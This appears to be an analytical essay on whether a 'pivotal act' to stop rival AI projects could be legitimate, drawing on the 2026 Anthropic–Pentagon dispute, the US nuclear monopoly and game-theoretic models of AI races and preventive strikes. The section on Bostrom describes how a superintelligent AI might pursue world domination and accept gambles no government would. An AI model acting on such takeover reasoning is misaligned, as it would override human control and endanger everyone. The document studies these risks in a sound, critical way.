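The OpenAI staff letter is weaker evidence about legitimacy, because staff who resented an unexplained decision and staff who wanted to protect their shares would both have signed it. Employees were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that money at risk. Microsoft had also said it would have jobs for them, so they risked little by refusing. Because the letter was public, each employee could see how many others had signed.

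### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from one of its customers, the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

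On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" and exclude it from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

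In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Officials began to comply the same day. The agency that manages federal personnel blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, "per POTUS". The Treasury and other agencies followed within a week.

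A federal judge, Rita Lin, later held that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. Many officials had therefore carried out an unlawful order received through social media, some within hours. The order was easy to obey because it mostly meant switching to another company's software. Still, their compliance is discouraging for anyone who expects officials to check whether a president has the authority to give an order before they carry it out.

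The courts were slower and disagreed with each other. Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that restored the earlier position but did not require the department to use Claude. Her final ruling came on 27 August, six months after the original posts. Anthropic had also challenged a second designation, made under a different law, in the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court declined to suspend the designation on 8 April, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. On 25 September, it ruled for the department by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block military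 uses.

The two courts applied different definitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerned sabotage by an adversary, while the appeals court read the law in its own case as covering manipulation by any person, whatever their motive. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think that law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

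The dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026. The department could still exclude Claude from its systems, but Lin's ruling against the broader measures remained in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

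Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the military. Hegseth had told the company that the department had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break. One supplier's refusal has little effect when others offer something similar. But a decisive act would depend on an AI well ahead of all others, and the actor could not replace its developer without losing that lead. The government's behaviour suggests how much it matters whether a developer can be replaced. The department's negotiator told Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal, and by April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

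The developer would have to refuse early, though. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the department had installed it, and that the company's restrictions were purely contractual. The appeals court's majority answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the department would need those versions. Both points seem right, since a developer can withhold its next model or train it to refuse certain tasks, but cannot take back a model it has already delivered.

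The punishment may also affect what other companies do. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In the earlier arithmetic, the designation raised *R*, the cost of refusing, for every supplier.

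Public opinion also partly supported Anthropic. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country. Engineers asked to help disable a supposedly dangerous AI project might not be able to appeal to such a widely shared objection.

### How often staff stay silent

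Employees at other companies supported Anthropic, but few went beyond signing letters. Fortune (2026) reported in March that nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI had urged their employers to refuse the same two uses. Their letter described the government's strategy much as Singh might have: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Fortune named only one person who had left OpenAI over the controversy, its head of hardware and robotics, whereas over 90% of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave in 2023. Money probably explains much of the difference, because refusing in 2023 protected the value of employees' shares, but in 2026 it meant giving up a job.

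Employers can also make it harder for staff to organise. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. By May 2026, a letter against a new Pentagon deal had about a thousand signatures. One person told Fortune (2026) that Google had learned from Maven and had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

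A survey by the Movchan Agency suggests that many AI workers do not voice concerns even to their colleagues. As reported in Mousicos (2026), *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, 82% said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

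The 82% would not necessarily help with an illegitimate act. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, and some of those concerns may have been minor. Somebody who kept quiet once may have spoken up at other times. But the reasons people gave are worrying, because they would apply even more strongly to an engineer who refused a direct order. If most people hide their doubts, each will also underestimate how many colleagues would join a refusal.

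Formal protection might help a little. OpenAI (2026) published a policy in January that protects employees' right to raise concerns about safety, the law or company rules. Such a policy can reduce the fear of dismissal, but it can't stop other companies from rejecting someone with a reputation for causing trouble.

### Whether autocracies face the same limit

Autocrats also need people to carry out their orders, but they need the active support of fewer people than elected leaders do. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the people whose support keeps a leader in power the "winning coalition". In a democracy, this can be close to half of the voters. In a dictatorship, it may be a few generals, security chiefs and party officials, whom the leader can reward individually. A dictator could therefore safely take a decisive action that most citizens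 would reject, as long as this small group benefits.

The small group is also the main threat to the leader. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth. How much insiders restrain a leader varies between regimes. Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that civilian regimes whose elites can punish the leader are about as cautious in starting conflicts as democracies. Dictators who personally control appointments and the security services start more conflicts.

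Two cases from communist states show that refusals can fail or succeed. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, a military court sent him to prison, and the army carried out the massacre in June. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, and the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Other units held back or changed sides, and the coup collapsed in three days. Xu refused largely alone, whereas the KGB officers could see that the army was divided and that the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, was openly resisting.

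Autocrats try to prevent the second situation by making everyone's agreement visible. On 21 February 2022, three days before the full invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin had senior officials take turns on television endorsing the recognition of two breakaway Ukrainian regions. The event resembles the coup plotters' meeting with the generals. Each official had watched the others agree, and none could later claim to have opposed the policy.

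Democracies have more places where somebody can object than autocracies do, and their courts and legislatures can tell everyone at once that an order lacks authority. But the same institutions can also make an order harder to refuse. If Congress voted for an act and the courts upheld it, an engineer who refused to carry it out would have few allies and little legal protection. An autocrat cannot get that kind of authorisation and has to rely more on fear and rewards, which often means promoting loyal people over able ones. These methods make refusal less likely, but passing over able people is a serious handicap for an operation that needs the country's best engineers and officers.

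## Why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Some people urged Truman's government to use or threaten force to stop other countries from getting the bomb, which would have been decisive in much the same sense as the action AI strategists propose. Truman never ordered it, so officials had no order to refuse. Historians disagree about whether he held back because Americans thought a preventive war was wrong or because they could not have won one.

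### The proposals for force

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, made the most carefully argued public case for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it got the bomb. Blackwell describes his argument in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, which reviews the political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000). Russell would have accepted carrying out the threat. He thought a war in which only one side had nuclear weapons would be terrible, but better than a later war in which both did. Under his plan, a world government would then keep the peace. He doubted that the Americans would do this, because of their "respect for international justice".

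After 1949, Russell argued for accommodation with the communist countries and tended to deny that he had ever proposed anything else. Quester thinks the two positions may have been consistent, because once the Soviet Union could retaliate, the same threat might have started the two-sided war that Russell wanted to prevent.

Other advocates of preventive war had more influence over weapons or policy. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, lists Winston Churchill, then out of office; Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project; the mathematician John von Neumann; and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay. The study nevertheless concludes that the government never seriously contemplated such a war during the monopoly.

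*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report by the board that evaluated the American nuclear tests at Bikini. The board wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes" about what counts as aggression, so that its forces could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, agreed that Truman should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. They added that the decision was political and belonged to the president. Defence Secretary James Forrestal explained in his covering letter that the paragraphs proposed legislation to redefine aggression and make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

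The board therefore wanted Congress to authorise a first strike in advance, by changing the legal meaning of striking first. Truman, who later wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace", did not adopt the idea.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States also proposed international control of nuclear production. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations for an authority that would own or control every dangerous stage, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect all countries. The authority would punish violations, and no state could use its Security Council veto to avoid punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

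The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, and work out controls afterwards. The Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs.

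The plan faced other obstacles besides the order of its steps. According to the Office of Net Assessment's study, the Soviet dictator Joseph Stalin may have feared that foreign managers would destabilise his closed country, and he was in any case determined to have the bomb. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* dates the Soviet crash programme to a decree Stalin signed two weeks after Hiroshima. The plan would also have left the Americans with a hidden advantage, because if the agreement had broken down, everyone would have raced to build bombs and only the Americans had already built one.

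In December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This was a strong mandate by most procedural standards, but the plan went no further because it could not work without the Soviet Union. The governments it most needed to restrain were not among the ten that voted for it, and the Soviet Union could expect the same majority to outvote it in any body that carried out the plan.

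By 1950, American officials also valued negotiation because it helped secure public support on their own side. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper from April of that year, advised that the public in free countries would support firm policies only if their governments stayed ready to negotiate. It added that for some time any offer of a general settlement "could be only a tactic". An actor may therefore propose a joint process mainly to win support for acting alone.

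### The case for moral and democratic reluctance

*NSC 68* contains the best-known official rejection of preventive war. It called the idea "generally unacceptable to Americans" and warned that "the shock of responsibility for a surprise attack would be morally corrosive". It predicted that many Americans would doubt that the war was just and that their government had tried every peaceful option in good faith, and that a larger share of people abroad would have the same doubts, particularly in Western Europe. These doubts would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order after victory.

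The last point is that an illegitimate act destroys cooperation the actor will need later. NSC 68 gave less support to the claim that a democracy cannot carry out such an act at all, because it predicted that the American people "would probably rally in support of the war effort" and that the doubts would matter mostly afterwards.

The political scientist Scott Silverstone traces the history of this reluctance in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003). He separates several reasons people gave for thinking that democracies could not start preventive wars. One was that voters would not accept sure losses now to avoid uncertain ones later. Another was that voters would find it immoral to kill people who had not attacked them. The diplomat George Kennan argued that a preventive war needs secrecy and speed, which a government with separated powers cannot manage. The political scientist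 Randall Schweller claimed that the only great powers that had started preventive wars were non-democratic.

*The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005) quotes Truman's view that preventive wars are "weapons of dictators". The government also acted on this view. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the State Department disowned the speech. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

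All of this evidence dates from 1950. A Soviet bomb had ended the monopoly by then, so Truman also had practical reasons to reject preventive war. *NSC 68* was also written to win support for a large military build-up, so its drafters had reason to make the alternatives look bad. There is less evidence from the monopoly years. In July 1948, Truman refused to transfer the bombs from a civilian commission to the armed forces. He told officials that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

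Truman's remark was about killing civilians, and he would presumably have objected even if the United Nations had approved an attack. A moral objection to what an act does is different from a belief that the actor has no right to decide on it. Explanations of American restraint that rely on "norms" usually combine the two, but only the second is about legitimacy.

### The case for incapacity

The monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. According to figures the government later declassified, the United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It had about 170 in 1949. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one of the early bombs, and until 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers that could carry them.

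In May 1949, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon reported on a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs, more than twice the stockpile of the previous summer, on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people. As Gentile recounts, it concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight and might strengthen it.

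The Soviet army could have taken Western Europe. American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, and Western intelligence estimated that the Soviet army had 175 divisions, although many were far below full strength. The war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 assumed that the Western allies would lose the continent and have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa, as they had in the Second World War. The countries that the United States most wanted to protect would have suffered the consequences of an American attack. Holloway notes that military planners on both sides expected a long war that the atomic bomb could not win by itself.

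A smaller attack on the Soviet nuclear programme might have avoided some of this, but the Americans did not know where all the important sites were. They also had less time than they expected, because the Soviet test came several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely. A government that expects to keep its lead until 1953 can postpone a decision in 1948, but it may lose that lead before it decides.

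The Office of Net Assessment's study accepts most of these facts but argues that they explain little. If the government had wanted to keep its monopoly by force, it could have built bombs faster after 1945 and kept a larger army. The study also points out that Japan had surrendered after two bombs and that Stalin privately feared the American arsenal. On this view, American military weakness resulted from a reluctance to use force, and the most important cause was that Americans did not see themselves as people who start wars.

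The argument is a good reason not to treat the number of bombs as a fixed constraint, but it goes too far. Voters wanted their soldiers home in 1945 and Congress wanted to spend less, but neither fact is evidence that either objected to preventive war. The reactors that made plutonium also had technical trouble, and many scientists had left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Japan was a poor comparison because it had already lost its navy and most of its empire.

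### Separating the two explanations

Either factor would have been enough to prevent a war between 1945 and 1948. Times when one changed more than the other help show how much each contributed.

The United States also did not attack in the first years after its monopoly ended, when it could do far more damage than before and still expect limited retaliation at home. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second bomb only in November 1949 and for a third at the end of December. The American stockpile reached about 300 bombs in 1950 and more than 1,100 in 1953. American restraint in this period supports the moral explanation, but the danger to Europe may also explain it, because the Soviet army could still have overrun Western Europe and Soviet bombs now threatened European cities.

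Officials came closer to preventive war in these years than Schweller's generalisation suggests. In a memorandum of September 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower wondered whether the duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, though he later rejected the idea. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars thought. In Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, the political scientist Richard Betts credits Trachtenberg with admitting that the documents had changed his mind on this. But Betts complains that Trachtenberg does not say strongly enough why preventive war is a bad idea. Officials discussed preventive war in so many documents that no norm can have made it unthinkable.

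The second comparison is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the United States faced a far weaker opponent with no nuclear weapons. In Congress, 77% of senators and 69% of representatives voted to authorise force. Silverstone found that opponents mainly gave moral objections to preventive war, but that these opponents were a minority and mostly liberals. Supporters were willing to act on a threat they admitted was hard to prove because, after the attacks of 2001, they connected it with terrorism. The case shows that Americans' reluctance to start a war can give way when victory looks easy and the threat looks frightening. It does not show that the public would accept a president acting without permission, since Congress had authorised the war.

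The main reason a preventive war was unattractive before 1949 was therefore probably that the United States lacked the capacity for one. Reluctance helps explain why leaders did not try harder to build that capacity, and why they still refused to attack when their arsenal had grown. Much of that reluctance was horror at killing millions of people. Concern about legitimacy appears mainly in leaders' worries about allies and the postwar order. They took it into account, but the record contains no example of it stopping an attack they otherwise wanted.

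We also cannot learn from the monopoly whether officials would have refused to carry out an attack. Several officers wanted one, and the restraint came from the president.

### Bostrom's account of unused advantages

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the monopoly in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom (2014) thinks the United States may have had, or been able to get, a decisive strategic advantage, and could in theory have used it to create a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the top of the world. He gives five reasons why human organisations may decline such a chance:

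- They get less and less value from additional resources. A state would not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much, although the expected amount of territory is the same.
- They do not always try to get the best expected result. They may settle for a good enough outcome, follow moral rules against certain actions or act out a social role.
- They are uncertain about what would happen.
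- They have trouble coordinating. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty may later do the same to the other twenty-five, so each conspirator has reason to be afraid.
- Taking over is costly in lives, money and political support.

Bostrom argues that these reasons might not restrain a superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals. It could value each additional resource as much as the last and accept a gamble that no government would. It could forecast better than people, and copies of it that shared a goal would not need to fear betrayal by each other. A commenter in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, gives the example of a gamble with even chances of world domination and destruction, which the United States would probably have refused but an AI indifferent to risk might accept.

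Only some of this applies to a decisive act with AI, because the people who control the system would carry it out. They would still have moral rules, careers and a limited willingness to take risks. But their AI could reduce their uncertainty, and perhaps the number of colleagues they had to trust. Above all, it could reduce the harm done. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anybody. He expects that a first strike would then be much more tempting, and he doubts that there would be a convincing moral objection if the country used its position to set up a fair world government. That depends on whether good results are enough to give someone the right to rule, and Pettit and Christiano would deny that they are.

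### What is different about AI

Casualties are probably the most important difference. An attack by Truman would have killed millions of people, and his own officers did not expect it to win the war. If an AI could disable competing data centres without killing anyone, the strongest reason for restraint in the 1940s would be gone, and restraint would depend much more on objections about who had the right to decide. The vote on Iraq suggests that these objections may be weak if the government presents the danger persuasively.

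The second difference is who would hold the capability. A civilian commission kept the American bombs, and only the elected president could order their use, so generals who favoured war could only argue for it. A company might develop the most capable AI, and a few executives could have access to it before any government understood what it could do. The nuclear monopoly also happened to belong to a democracy, so Truman's restraint is weak evidence of what Stalin would have done with the same four years.

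A lead in AI would also be easier to hide. Everyone knew about the bomb after Hiroshima, so politicians, allies and philosophers could argue about its use for years. If a developer kept its lead secret, nobody outside could object. Secrecy would rule out Russell's approach too, because a developer cannot threaten people with a power they do not know it has.

Finally, some attacks on AI projects might be reversible. An actor that shut down computers with software could turn them back on if it had misjudged the threat, whereas nobody could have restored 70 bombed cities. This makes an attack easier to justify, but its effects are also less permanent, because the owners could repair or replace the machines. Quester doubted that even a preventive nuclear war would have permanently solved the problem of nuclear weapons, since the United States would have had to keep every other country from building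 them afterwards.

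## How rivals and partners react to a plan before it is carried out

A plan for a decisive act could leak from the developer's staff, and suppliers or foreign intelligence services might notice the preparations. Anyone who learned of the plan could respond long before the act, while the developer was still too weak to stop them.

### What the intention costs

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch imagined an institution that expects to shut down all other AGI projects by force, through hacking, physical sabotage, media campaigns or threats. It would have to hire people who accept a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. These people would find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which would then stop wanting to help. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well, and colleagues might take a recruit's doubts as a sign of disloyalty. If the team got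 a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use the system before competitors could defend themselves or shut the team down, and might act rashly.

Critch expected other developers to find out about the plan, partly because employees move between companies. The developers would learn that somebody was prepared to invade their property, and they might fear for their safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and hurt people. They would also see that whoever finished first would control everyone else. Both beliefs give them a reason to work faster and take more risks, which increases the danger the plan was supposed to end.

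These are predictions rather than observations. Critch noted with relief that the successful AI companies of 2022 did not seem to have such plans. Hiring also involves a trade-off, because choosing staff who would not refuse orders makes the team more alarming to everyone else.

The AI researcher John Wentworth replied in the comments that Critch had listed problems without comparing the alternatives. Wentworth thought the question was whether aiming for a single-actor act would reduce the chance of extinction more than aiming for a joint one. He thought a single actor was "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed, even allowing for how others would react.

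Critch had suggested that a developer could instead show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to regulate AI. Wentworth's counterexample was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Its risks are easy to understand and no giant industry depends on it, but governments had not banned it.

Critch answered that Wentworth was ignoring what led up to the act. Critch argued that nobody could build a project capable of such an act without frightening other laboratories, so the comparison had to include the years of preparation. Wentworth replied that the comparison already included them, and that the single actor still did far better.

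Wentworth was right that the question is comparative, but the size of the claimed advantage is hard to believe. "Multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100, so a joint process would need to have at most a 1% chance of success. Wentworth did not defend such a figure, and partly conceded the point about a year later because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development. Another commenter doubted that the single actor's task was so easy, arguing that governments would treat the team as an enemy and rebuild whatever it destroyed.

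One commenter disputed Critch's claim about racing, arguing that developers already have so many reasons to race that one more makes little difference. Another proposed that nobody should plan a decisive act, but that a well-meaning team should carry one out if it finds itself able to. This approach would avoid recruiting a hostile staff, but it would not reassure rivals, who could predict what such a team would do.

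### A race between two equal developers

The forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* uses a simple game to examine how such plans affect racing. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to accelerate. An attempt to build advanced AI has probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to both. If an attempt succeeds, the winner gets *u*₁ and the other developer gets a smaller amount, *u*₂. If both accelerate, each is equally likely to win, so the expected value of success to each is *u*, the average of *u*₁ and *u*₂. If neither accelerates, both get 0.

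Suppose that a decisive act is possible. The first developer to succeed stops the other project, so the world runs the risk only once, even if both race. The expected payoffs are:

- **Both race:** (1 − *p*)*u* − *p* for each.
- **One races:** (1 − *p*)*u*₁ − *p* for the racer and (1 − *p*)*u*₂ − *p* for the other.
- **Neither races:** 0 for each.

If one developer races, the other always does better by racing too, because *u* is larger than *u*₂ and the danger is the same either way. Both racing is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Both holding back is also an equilibrium if *p* is greater than *u*₁/(1 + *u*₁).

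Now suppose that no decisive act is possible. If both race, the second project continues after the first succeeds, so the world runs the risk twice. Each developer's expected payoff is then (1 − *p*)²*u* − [1 − (1 − *p*)²]. Both racing is now an equilibrium only if *p* is below (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/(2 + *u*₁ + *u*₂), while the condition for both holding back stays the same.

The post warns that its results were not checked carefully. These conditions are correct, but the post is wrong to state that, when a decisive act is possible, mutual restraint can never survive a small chance that the other player races by mistake. It can whenever *p* is above the threshold, because holding back is then strictly better than racing alone, and a small enough chance of a mistake does not change that.

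The table shows the equilibria when winning is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 0.6, with the total risk of catastrophe in brackets.

| Danger of each attempt | Decisive act possible | Decisive act impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Both race (5%) | Both race (about 10%) |
| 30% | Both race (30%) | One races (30%) |
| 60% | Both race (60%) or neither does (0%) | Neither races (0%) |

The possibility of a decisive act does encourage racing, as the post claims, but this does not always increase the danger. At 5%, it roughly halves the total risk, because the winner prevents a second attempt. At 30%, it leaves the total risk unchanged, provided that the developers in the right-hand column can settle which of them holds back. At 60%, it does harm, and each developer may race only because it expects the other to. The game therefore gives the strongest argument against a decisive act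 when AI is very dangerous, which is what people who favour such an act usually believe.

The game holds *p* fixed, although developers in a hurry would probably take less care. It also leaves out the possibility that one player attacks the other.

### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state tries to get a monopoly on superintelligence, rival governments will disable the project rather than wait. They argue that the attempt endangers rivals either way, because everyone may die if the state loses control of its AI, and the state can dominate them if it keeps control. Rivals could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, which are hard to hide and very expensive to protect.

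Hendrycks and colleagues argue that every great power could sabotage the others' AI projects, so none should dare to try for a monopoly. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They use it to criticise a congressional advisory commission's proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. They say China could see the project's facility by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed. A state preparing a decisive act would need a similar facility and face the same problem.

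Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race for superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Advocates of racing assume that the first superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But if both assumptions are true, rivals have a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. The leader can avoid serious danger of war only under one of three conditions:

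- Its rivals have not realised how important superintelligence is, in which case there is no race to win.
- It can hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much power, equipment and staff.
- Its rivals think they may win, which means a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem, because rivals who cannot keep up by stealing the leader's research have more reason to attack.

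Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one side gets 2 and the other gets 0. Read in the usual way, their table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other side does. The game is a trust dilemma only if the lone racer gets the 2.

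With that correction, a state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *q* should also hold back if 10*q* is greater than 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above one in nine. That requires little trust, but the threshold depends on the reward for being the only one to race. If that reward is 9 instead of 2, the state needs to be more than 50% confident, and if it is above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of racing presumably believe it is above 10, because they expect to control the AI and to escape attack. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt this when the lead is short, but their argument is weaker against an actor that can finish before its rivals understand what is happening. A game-theoretic model from RAND, an American research institute, suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

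### Whether a rival would really attack

Other researchers at RAND are sceptical that AI will lead to war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, identifies the variables that would push a state towards attacking. A 2025 article by Burdette and other colleagues is titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), draws on the RAND work to list reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the other side's programme. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

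Rendall and colleagues do not think these reasons are conclusive. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Clark (2025) notes in *Import AI 430* that if war becomes more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, as the RAND research suggests, then informing them about it could be dangerous.

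*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives a formula that helps show what the two sides disagree about. Let *c* be the rival's loss from a war now, and *V* its loss if the leader later dominated it. The rival does better to wait if it thinks the chance of domination is below *c*/*V*. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, this threshold is 10%.

Uncertainty can easily keep a rival below the 10% threshold for attacking. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the leader would get one first and a 30% chance that the leader would then use it to dominate others. The combined chance is 7.5%, so the rival waits. If an attack has only a 50% chance of working, the threshold doubles to 20%, because the rival may fight a war and be dominated anyway. The sceptics' case is therefore strong while superintelligence remains speculative,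 but it weakens as AI improves and the first two probabilities rise.

Two other proposals are meant to keep states from wanting to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, and on countering rivals' new weapons. A state that can survive a rival's success loses less from it, so *V* in the formula falls and the threshold rises.

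Rivals respond to the plans they think exist, which may differ from the real ones. In September 2026, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, described a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) as suggesting military strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. A reader who looked for this proposal in the report could not find it. The report mainly analyzes how AGI might change the balance of power, and argues that building it would not automatically bring dominance.

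Rivals may also not distinguish a company from its government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. A company that openly discussed a decisive act could therefore expose its country to retaliation, even if the government had never heard of the idea.

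### Promising not to use an advantage

If rivals attack because they fear what the leader will do, the leader could try to convince them that it won't. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might make such an assurance credible. Under a policy they call "restraint", the United States would not threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made that easy. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a war with China would be terrible for the United States even if it won.

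The paper gives two reasons why rivals might not believe such a promise. First, power can shift. A trillion-dollar fine would restrain almost any government today but might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Second, intentions can shift, because a new government may be more aggressive, or the same leaders may become so when domination comes within reach. Even a rival that completely trusts the current president should attack if it thinks the chance of such a change is above *c*/*V*. If that threshold were 10%, a country that elects a new president every four or eight years would find it hard to reassure anyone for long.

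Patell and Guest then look at "costly signals", actions that are supposed to make a promise believable because they disadvantage whoever takes them. The most familiar is *tying hands*, where the leader arranges to suffer a penalty if it breaks its word. For example, a president who publicly promises to respect other countries' sovereignty would be embarrassed by breaking the promise. An aggressive government would make the same promise to avoid being attacked, so in their basic model the promise doesn't show whether a government is aggressive. Tying hands works only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from domination.

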